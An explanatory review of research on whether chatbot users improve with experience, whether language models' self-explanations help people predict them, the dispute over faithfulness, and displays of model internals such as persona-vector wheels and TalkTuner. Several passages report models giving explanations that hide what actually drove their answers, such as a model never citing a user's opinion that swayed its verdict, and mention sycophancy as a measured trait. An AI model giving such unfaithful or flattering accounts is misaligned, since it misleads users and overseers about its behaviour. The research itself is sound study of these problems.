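Long-standing users of Claude seem to get better results. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, in a sample of conversations from February 2026. The long-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrow type of task, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, country and kind of use.

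These adjustments don't remove the bias that arises if less successful users are more likely to quit. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. Nobody improves, but after six months 40 of the stronger users remain and only 20 of the weaker ones. If everyone uses the chatbot equally often, the remaining users succeed in 73.3% of their conversations. A new group like the original would succeed in 70%, so experience would appear to raise the success rate by 3.3 percentage points. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, and also that early adopters may have been more technically skilled from the start.

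Following the same people over time is a better test. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. People who went on to use Copilot on many days completed more tasks than light users from early on. Individuals' completion rates rose by only 0–2% over time. Changes across the whole user base were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Most of the overall change came from new users with different habits, which makes the same explanation more plausible for the ChatGPT prompts.

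The completion measure was rough and could have missed small improvements in prompting. A language model labelled the conversations, and two people who checked a sample agreed only 62% of the time. Hicke and Tomlinson found in public chat logs that "incomplete" often meant the user had no definite task and had written something like "Hi". Heavy users may therefore have been better at stating a task, or just more likely to have one.

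Success is also hard to judge from a transcript, because a user who accepts a wrong answer doesn't complain. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had language models label about 27,000 WildChat conversations for the user's skill with AI, the difficulty of the task and signs of failure. In their main analysis, 64% of conversations by the most skilled users contained a failure, compared with 24% for the least skilled. The most skilled users attempted harder tasks, and 59% of their failures were visible in the conversation, for instance because they objected to an answer. Only 12% of the least skilled users' failures were visible. Part of this difference comes from the labeling, since Potts and Sudhof counted questioning and refining answers as signs of skill. The share of highly skilled users stayed low throughout the period they studied, 2023 to 2025.

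Frequent users of generative AI sometimes do worse than people who use it less. In the DALL-E experiment, frequent users scored lower on average than those who used generative AI little. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who used generative AI more than a few times a week were over-represented among those who struggled with a Connect Four puzzle after losing access to an AI assistant. That result is exploratory and involves solving a puzzle alone, so frequent users may still have been better at prompting. The DALL-E result is more relevant because participants had to write prompts, but their earlier experience may have been with chatbots that remembered the conversation and worked with much looser descriptions.

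## Whether a model's own explanations help people predict it

A user puzzled by a language model's answer can ask the model why it gave that answer. The model's reply is called a self-explanation. An accurate self-explanation could show the user how the model would handle many related questions, which users seem to learn slowly at best from months of practice.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give an example of a sensible, factually correct explanation that misleads people about how the model will answer a related question. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said it wasn't.

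### How researchers test an explanation

The question about pork belly is a counterfactual, a changed version of an input. In a full test of simulatability, an observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer the counterfactual. Next, the observer reads the model's explanation of its first answer and predicts again. If the explanation is informative, the second prediction should be right more often than the first.

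In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tasks for testing explanations. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says how to change the input to get a different, desired output. The second task resembles rewriting a prompt.

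Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, replaced that second task with one easier to run on a large scale. People predicted what the model would do with an input someone else had edited, rather than editing it themselves. The later studies of language models described below kept this version.

Hase and Bansal also fixed several flaws in earlier tests. They measured how well people predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanation. In the forward test, they explained some examples and tested people on others, because an explanation can reveal the output it explains. They balanced the examples so that people couldn't score well by naming the correct answer instead of the model's answer.

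In one study, 32 students made more than 2,100 predictions of how small programs would classify film reviews or people's incomes. The explanations came from five methods, such as listing the words that counted most. One method raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and another raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. These were the only two of the 20 main comparisons to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about one. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

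Chen and colleagues then applied the test to explanations that language models write about themselves. They measured precision:

precision = counterfactuals where the model answered as the observer expected / counterfactuals where the explanation implied an answer

They also measured generality, which is higher when an explanation applies to a more varied set of questions. For example, a claim about what all humans eat is more general than a claim about what Muslims eat.

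On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision averaged about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012), although people's plausibility ratings agreed with each other moderately well (0.388). A user who trusts the explanations that sound best is therefore no more likely to predict the model correctly.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted the models without explanations. Guessing would be right half the time, and expecting the same answer to a similar question might be right much more often. In a separate check, the researchers made the models justify answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. So the content of an explanation strongly affects what observers expect, but this result doesn't show that a normal explanation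 is better than none.

### What an explanation adds for a predictor

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured predictions both with and without the explanation. They call the improvement normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them. The error rate falls from 30% to 21%, so the gain, which is the share of errors removed, is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.30. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives a gain of 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations misled the observer on average.

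Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. The second question in each pair, the counterfactual, came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. Measured as plain accuracy, the improvement was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes and 6% on moral dilemmas.

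One of those dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and women. GPT-5.2 should have continued straight again under that principle, but it chose to swerve into the men. Both choices spared the women, but GPT-5.2 did not mention this in its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

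Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if it led every predictor to the wrong answer. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. The smallest models had the highest rates, but leading models still had rates of around 6% to 9%.

All five predictors in this study were language models. The results therefore show that the explanations contain information a careful reader could use, but not that people would use it.

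Much of that information also has little to do with the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 models fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five model families, the replacement explanations kept 88% to 95% of the gain.

### The same test with people

Human predictors improved far less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a starting question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and later with it. Hong and Roth told them to predict the "robot's" answer, meaning GPT-4's, rather than give their own.

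| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 0.614 | 0.634 |

The formula above gives a human gain of 0.020 / 0.386, or about 5%. This is less than half the smallest gain in the study by Mayne and colleagues, though that study used different models and questions. Meanwhile, the volunteers' confidence rose by about 65% of the distance to the top of the scale.

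The improvement in accuracy could easily be due to chance, though the rise in confidence is much less likely to be. Each phase had 700 predictions, so a two-point rise is about 14 extra correct predictions. If the predictions were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, and a 95% range would be roughly −3 to +7 points. The same questions appeared in both phases, which could narrow this range, but each volunteer made many predictions, which could widen it.

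In their results section, Hong and Roth describe "modest and uneven improvements" in how accurately humans simulated the model when given its self-explanations, and they acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect small effects reliably. Their abstract overstates the human result when it says that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both humans and language models.

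The results also depended on how the researchers changed the question. Without explanations, volunteers were right 82% of the time when the follow-up changed only a word of quantity, such as "all" to "some". When the follow-up overturned an assumption in the original question, they were right 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. They probably expected too often that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Explanations raised the 36% only to 40%.

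When Hong and Roth gave a similar task to language models, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may have come from the models guessing more often when they had an explanation. On the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while random guessing on yes-or-no questions would match about half the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their observers were judging what an explanation logically implied. A language model can substitute fairly well for people on that narrower task and still be poor at predicting what they would expect from a chatbot.

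The volunteers also explained each prediction in writing. Hong and Roth picked out four situations from these notes:

| Situation | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation gives a rule that also covers the follow-up | People apply the rule and often predict correctly | A lunch programme serves only eligible pupils, so few pupils have guaranteed lunches |
| The follow-up is nearly the same question | People were already right, so the explanation adds little | A zoo does not currently house harbor seals |
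| The follow-up changes a condition that the explanation doesn't cover | People remain unsure | A dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", but the conditions then change |
| The explanation contains a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the next answer | People can switch from a right prediction to a wrong one | A comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs leads someone to assume the model will call police work dangerous |

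A user can spot the first situation fairly easily by looking for a general rule in the explanation and checking whether it covers the new case. The last situation is harder to spot because the detail seems relevant.

### Better explanations for the wrong reader

Explanations might help more in a different form. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation using three small open models. Each model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

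| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that influenced the answer most | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| An explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

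Quoting the key sentence was much more useful than rewording the evidence into smoother prose. The large advantage for step-by-step reasoning is more surprising, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth, in their earlier study, found a clear difference between reasoning written before an answer and an explanation written after it.

The difference may come from the task. Reasoning about a passage can repeat facts that help an observer answer another question about it, whichever model they are trying to predict. When Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict the other two, the improvement still averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when predicting the model that wrote it. In one of their examples, the follow-up question is about an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention one. An observer can use that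 fact to predict the answer but learns little from it about how the model works.

Another approach is to train a model to explain itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that looks for unexpected answers to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to find what caused them. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed, in 26 of 30 attempts, the numbers that a short piece of code would produce. The code called its two settings "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number it could produce. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

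The researchers trained two models on tens of thousands of such investigations, so that each model would explain its own unusual answers and list the edits that would change them. Five other language models then predicted the effects of new edits, with and without these explanations. Before the training, the explanations did not improve the predictions. Afterwards, they helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models gave confident, specific accounts that were often wrong. Strong predictors could already work out a good deal from the conversation, so believing these accounts was more likely to make their predictions worse.

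No people took part, so it isn't clear whether ordinary users would resemble the weak predictors or the strong ones. The untrained explanations failed to help, whereas Mayne and colleagues reported gains. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the results differ because the earlier study used orderly lists of patient or employee details, while theirs used odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. Their prompts are closer to what people type into a chatbot, but they selected cases where the answer was unexpected. Explanations may help more with routine answers, but users have less need to ask about those.

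### Reading the reasoning itself

Some products let users read the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. The model uses this text to produce the answer, which might make it seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. Users still have to recognise which parts affected the answer.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning affect a later one. The 80 participants, all with university degrees, saw excerpts of reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving school mathematics problems. Each of 50 questions showed one sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write something different at that point. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25%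 for guessing. When at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. Participants with more education or AI experience did no better.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began its next sentence differently. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gave the length of each sprint.

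One weakness of Levy and colleagues' test is that it counted any real change in the meaning of the next sentence, whether or not the change affected the answer. In this example, the model could still have mentioned the 60 metres a sentence later without the remark and reached the same total. The results are therefore good evidence that people can't tell which sentence led to which, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem.

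Readers can still use reasoning to check an answer, even if they misunderstand how the model used it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting GPT-5's reasoning, with 50 participants. The researchers planted a single mistake in some of the texts and asked participants to find it. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also marked correct reasoning as wrong more often, and showed high trust but little willingness to check.

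That is a reason for caution about designs such as the one in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which would divide reasoning into labelled parts and let users click on a part to see what it depends on. This could make a long argument easier to follow. But designers would need to test whether it helps people find more mistakes, rather than just ask which version they like, because people could prefer a version that makes mistakes harder to find.

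Developers also have reasons to produce reasoning that people find hard to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that training other models on R1's long reasoning gave the highest accuracy, but people rated that reasoning the least predictable and comprehensible. Summaries were easier to follow but less useful for training. Developers could train a model on the full text and show users a summary, though summarizing adds another step where important information can be lost.

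Sometimes the original reasoning, too, leaves out what influenced the model's choice. Karvonen and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A user who believed the reasoning and wanted more variety might ask for less popular shows, even though shuffling the list would have worked.

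### The dispute over faithfulness

Faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer, is different from simulatability. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete printout of a network's numbers would be perfectly faithful but useless for prediction. Conversely, the borrowed explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues improved predictions even though they came from a different model.

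Researchers test a model's explanations by looking for contradictions with its behaviour, because nobody can directly read the true reason for an answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) did this in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* In one example, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a biology degree. The researchers asked it to make a small edit to the CV that would change its answer, and it replaced the degree with one in computer science. When they gave it the edited CV in a new conversation, it accepted the applicant, as its explanation implied. The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. The models they tested are now several generations old.

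Other researchers plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation acknowledges the cue's effect. Karvonen and colleagues used posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion to each prompt. In the cases where this opinion changed a large Qwen model's verdict, the model never gave the opinion as a reason when asked to explain. After training on explanations, it gave the opinion as a reason in 61% of those cases, but also in 31% of the cases where the opinion had made little or no difference.

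Mayne and colleagues object that tests like these depend on tricking a model or catching it in an error, which becomes harder as models improve. If the planted cue doesn't change a model's answer, the test can't show whether the model's explanations are faithful. They argue for testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, as a faithful one should.

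Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that tests based on changing the input can show whether an explanation is faithful. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer because of a missing comma. It may also ignore part of the input and rely on what it learned in training. Any of these could make an explanation fail the test for reasons unrelated to its faithfulness. They also argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no special access to how it produced that answer.

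Mayne and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They estimated how much randomness limited their results by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score, and the rest must come from imperfect explanations or imperfect predictors. They also used real cases as counterfactuals, which avoids the strange inputs that deleting words can produce.

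It is less clear whether models know something about themselves that an outsider can't work out. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations gave gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations from other models, and they interpret the difference as self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. Both results can be right, since the first concerns written explanations and the second trained predictions, but they suggest that any advantage from self-knowledge is small.

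Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether an explanation helps people make better decisions, and add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. That warning seems right for a doctor choosing a treatment. But someone who revises a prompt based on a wrong explanation often just has to try once more, provided they can tell whether the new answer is better.

### Predicting an answer and finding a better prompt

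The human experiments above measured prediction. None asked people to rewrite a prompt after reading an explanation, which is a different skill. Suppose only one of ten possible edits would fix a prompt. A user who expects every edit to fail is right about nine of them but never finds the fix. A user who expects three edits to work, including the right one, is right about only eight but finds the fix within three attempts.

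If an explanation turned the first person into the second, accuracy would fall from 0.90 to 0.80 and the normalized gain would be −1. By that measure the explanation would look very harmful, even though it had solved the user's problem. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by testing equal numbers of edits that work and edits that don't. But their predictors only judged edits the system had already generated, while users have to think of their own.

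Anyone with access to the model can also send the edited prompt instead of predicting the answer, a point Karvonen and colleagues make about their own task. Prediction is more useful when a test is slow or expensive, as with an AI that works for hours before showing a result, or when the user can't judge whether the new answer is correct. Most of the evidence here comes from questions with short answers. Chen and colleagues note that open-ended writing is harder to study because several different summaries could follow from the same explanation.

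For ordinary prompting, an explanation could be most useful as a source of edits to try. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 attempts, Qwen3-8B wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson. Its reasoning usually contained nothing about how it would portray him, and never contained any acknowledgment that the prompt asked for the opposite. Replacing his name with an invented one reduced the problem to 3 of 30 attempts. A useful explanation would have shown the user that the famous name was overriding the description, but the model's reasoning gave no hint of this.

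Madsen and colleagues' test suggests a more direct method than asking the model why an answer was bad, and it returns to the task that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. The user can ask the model for the smallest change to the prompt that would produce a better answer, and then try it. Llama 2 70B could do this reliably for film reviews but not for the other tasks in the study, and newer models may do better. It is better to try the edited prompt in a new conversation, because in the old one the model may give the requested answer only because the user just asked for it.

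## Showing users what happens inside the model

Researchers can also measure what happens inside a language model and show users the results. This can help even if the model doesn't describe itself accurately, provided the researchers measured the right thing and users know what to do with the results.

Most of these tools are for specialists. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gives eleven examples of interfaces to the internals of AI models, and only three are for lay users.

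### How a trait becomes a direction

A language model turns the words of a prompt into long lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and turns the result back into words. The numbers in the middle are called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Each layer produces one list for every token. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each list contains 5,120 numbers.

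Just as two numbers mark a point on a map, a list of 5,120 numbers marks a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. If the activations tend to shift the same way when the model's answers become more empathetic, that shift is a direction in the space, like north-east on the map. A persona vector is such a direction for a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that software can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

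Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used persona vectors to show people what kind of chatbot their system prompt would produce. They worked with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and eight traits: empathy, sociality, encouragement, humour, formality, toxicity, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination. For empathy, the method went like this:

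1. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts. One prompt in a pair asked for compassion and deep understanding, and the other asked for detachment.
2. Claude also wrote 40 questions about situations such as a close friend losing a job. Llama answered every question under all ten system prompts, which gave 400 answers.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated the empathy of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers kept answers to the compassionate prompts that scored above 50 and answers to the detached prompts that scored below 50.
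4. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers in each group.
5. They subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one. The difference is the persona vector.

If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 5) for compassionate answers and (1, 1) for detached ones, the persona vector would be their difference, (3, 4).

To score a user's system prompt, the researchers take the activations at its last token and measure how far they extend in the direction of the persona vector. If **a** is the list of activations and **b** is the persona vector:

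score = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom is the length of the persona vector, here √(3² + 4²), or 5. If the system prompt's activations are (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. Activations of (6, −2) would also score 2, because the score measures only a prompt's position along this line.

The ranges of raw scores varied widely between traits, so the researchers rescaled them. Claude wrote 50 system prompts per trait that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible, and the researchers used the most extreme scores as the ends of each trait's scale. If the highest empathy score was 8, a score of 2 would appear as 25% empathetic. A negative score would appear under the opposite label, "unempathetic".

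The display is a wheel with a wedge for each of the 16 labels, and a longer wedge means a stronger trait. Desirable traits are green, potentially harmful ones are red, and stylistic ones are grey. Users can see the wheel before the chatbot starts writing.

Karny and colleagues checked the scores with another 25 prompts per trait, in which Claude tried to express the trait at five levels. They calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the intended level accounts for. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for five traits and about 0.56 for encouragement and sycophancy, but only 0.34 for hallucination. They used the same prompts to choose which layer to measure, so these figures may be slightly too high.

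### Eighty people design a chatbot

Eighty people on Prolific wrote a system prompt for a companion chatbot that would offer emotional support in difficult times. They predicted, from 0 to 10, where the chatbot would fall on each of the eight scales. Then 42 of them saw the wheel, and the other 38 saw only the names and definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could change the system prompt.

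On average, participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 labels the researchers analysed. (They left out toxicity because no chatbot scored as toxic.) Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. But their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 labels. For empathy, the correlation was 0.68, so people whose prompts scored higher on empathy also tended to predict more of it.

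The wheel made little difference to what participants did next:

| Average | Without the wheel | With the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot after chatting (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |
| Different system prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Agreement that they got the character they wanted (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. The two groups' final chatbots scored similarly, and the groups were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Participants who saw the wheel still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05.

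Participants may have had little reason to revise their prompts. Both groups were already satisfied with their chatbots, and nearly any sensible prompt for a supportive companion would produce an acceptable chatbot. Several participants also complained that ten minutes was too short to test and improve a chatbot. One participant who made changes found small adjustments difficult because a new prompt altered the character more than expected.

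The evidence that the wheel increased trust is weak. The group that saw it already reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Of the ten questionnaire comparisons, only trust after the chat differed significantly at the 5% level. If the wheel had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

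### Were the participants wrong?

Karny and colleagues conclude that people have systematically biased ideas of what their system prompts will do. But they compared people's predictions with the persona scores, and nobody rated how the chatbots behaved in the conversations. The R² check compares a score with the trait level specified in a prompt, so it doesn't show that people find a chatbot's replies more empathetic when its empathy score is higher.

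Some of the apparent error could come from the units. The wheel showed a prompt's raw score as a percentage of the most extreme test prompt's score, and participants had no way of knowing what the researchers' most extreme prompts were like. If a participant predicted 80% empathy for a prompt with a raw score of 4, the prediction would be perfect if the most extreme test prompt scored 5. If that prompt scored 8, the wheel would show 50% and the participant would seem too optimistic. The 0-to-10 scale also had only five steps on each side of the middle, which Karny and colleagues acknowledge may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended.

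The researchers also noticed that short prompts got stronger scores than long ones with the same meaning. A participant who described the same character in more detail could therefore get a weaker score even if the chatbot was no less empathetic.

The zero point is another possible problem. In the two-number example, the average detached answer, (1, 1), has a score of 1.4, so the wheel would label it 18% empathetic. The formula measures from zero, which may not lie halfway between the two groups of answers. This would not show up in R², because adding the same amount to every score leaves R² unchanged. A misplaced zero or badly chosen end points could explain why predictions in the experiment rose and fell with the scores but missed them on average.

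The count of 11 is also less informative than it looks, because the 15 labels are the ends of only eight scales. Someone who expects a chatbot to be funnier than its score indicates will usually also expect it to be less serious, and the study counts these as two separate errors.

The hallucination result is the least reliable because the score barely tracked the level requested in the prompts. One participant, who had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw on the wheel that these were not a priority and then received false information from the chatbot. A single case can't validate the score, but the researchers hoped to give users this kind of warning.

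### Watching the traits change during a conversation

A second experiment in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a wheel that changed during the chat. It used a larger Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, and six traits, each with an R² of at least 0.90. The researchers supplied two system prompts, one for a helpful assistant and one for a bold character willing to play any role, rather than having the 246 participants write their own.

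All participants first chatted without a display. In a second session, one group again had no display, a second saw a wheel based only on the system prompt, and a third saw a wheel that updated after every message. The updating version also charted each trait's history and flagged the trait that had just changed most. Participants rated the chatbot's traits before and after each chat, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from the scores.

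In the first session, chatting moved people's ratings further from the scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.64 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-playing character. In the second session, people who saw either wheel rated the chatbot's average traits about 0.36 standard deviations more accurately than those who saw none. The updating wheel helped more than the fixed one. Only people without a wheel became more confident in their predictions. Trust also rose only in that group, which further weakens the earlier finding that the wheel increased trust.

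This experiment shows that people can read the display and remember roughly what it showed. It is much less clear whether they understood the chatbot better, because the researchers graded their answers against the numbers on the display. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply copy an answer because they had to combine readings from a whole conversation. That makes the task harder, but it doesn't change what the answers were graded against.

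One participant, for example, asked for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator, ignored the wheel, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the study counted the rating as a very large error. Yet Karny and colleagues describe the replies as supportive on the surface. The activations may have revealed a coldness that would have appeared later, or the participant may have been right about the replies and the score was measuring something else. Independent readers of the transcript could have helped settle the question.

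The scores may also miss some changes in behaviour. In simulations with the assistant prompt, messages designed to make the chatbot more empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66, but messages designed to make it more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either this chatbot was hard to make sycophantic, or the score was not very sensitive to sycophancy.

The most promising sign that the wheel could help with prompting came from a participant who watched it after each question and noted which questions moved it most. Users could learn this way how their messages affect the model, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone could use this knowledge to get a better answer.

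### The model's picture of the user

Another display, TalkTuner, shows what the model has inferred about the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and describe it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. It estimates the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updates the estimates during the conversation.

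The estimates come from probes, small classifiers that calculate a probability from a weighted sum of the activations. To train them, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users whose age, gender and other traits were known. They added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained the probes on the activations at the last token. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training.

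TalkTuner also lets users correct the picture. If a user sets gender to male, the software adds a multiple of the "male" direction to the activations while the model writes its next answer:

new activations = old activations + N × direction

N controls the strength of the change. For each attribute, the researchers tested this on 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question with opposite settings, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the activations changed the answers.

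Some of the changes would be hard for a user to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. Someone who saw only that answer would have no reason to suspect it depended on the model's guess about their income.

Chen and colleagues had 19 people use TalkTuner to choose a party outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise programme. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all the participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. The dashboard's probes weren't given this information, but the study can't show how well they would distinguish between users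 in a more varied group.

The dashboard could be useful even when it showed something false about the user. One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses saw that the model had classified him as a woman, which explained the suggestions. He could have fixed the problem with the control or by adding a few words to his prompt.

Five participants preferred the controls to writing prompts because they didn't want to keep typing their details. For them, TalkTuner was a substitute for writing better prompts. Another participant said the display "makes me analyze how I was speaking", which suggests it may affect how people write prompts, but the study did not compare the prompts people wrote with and without it.

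Participants also used the controls to look for bias, and nearly half found some. When one man lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status, the chatbot cut a requested ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said this made her sad. These discoveries lowered some people's trust in the chatbot, while accurate estimates raised it. That seems healthier than trust that rises whatever the display shows. However, the controls change the model's activations by an amount the researchers chose, so the biases they expose may be stronger than those a user would meet in ordinary conversation.

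### Highlighting the words that mattered

A display can also show which parts of a prompt most influenced the output. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, present a tool that does this for a piece of output the developer chooses. For each token in the prompt, the tool calculates a gradient, which measures how much the model's prediction of that output would change if the numbers representing the token changed slightly. Tokens with larger gradients get darker highlights.

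Tenney and colleagues describe a developer who prompts a model to recommend dishes and includes three worked examples. For a test customer who likes cheese but can't eat eggs, the model recommends a quiche despite writing that it contains eggs. The developer clicks on the recommendation, and one of the darkest highlights falls on a line in an example about onion soup. That line correctly states that the customer dislikes onions, but the next line is "You have to try it." The developer fixes the example and reruns the test.

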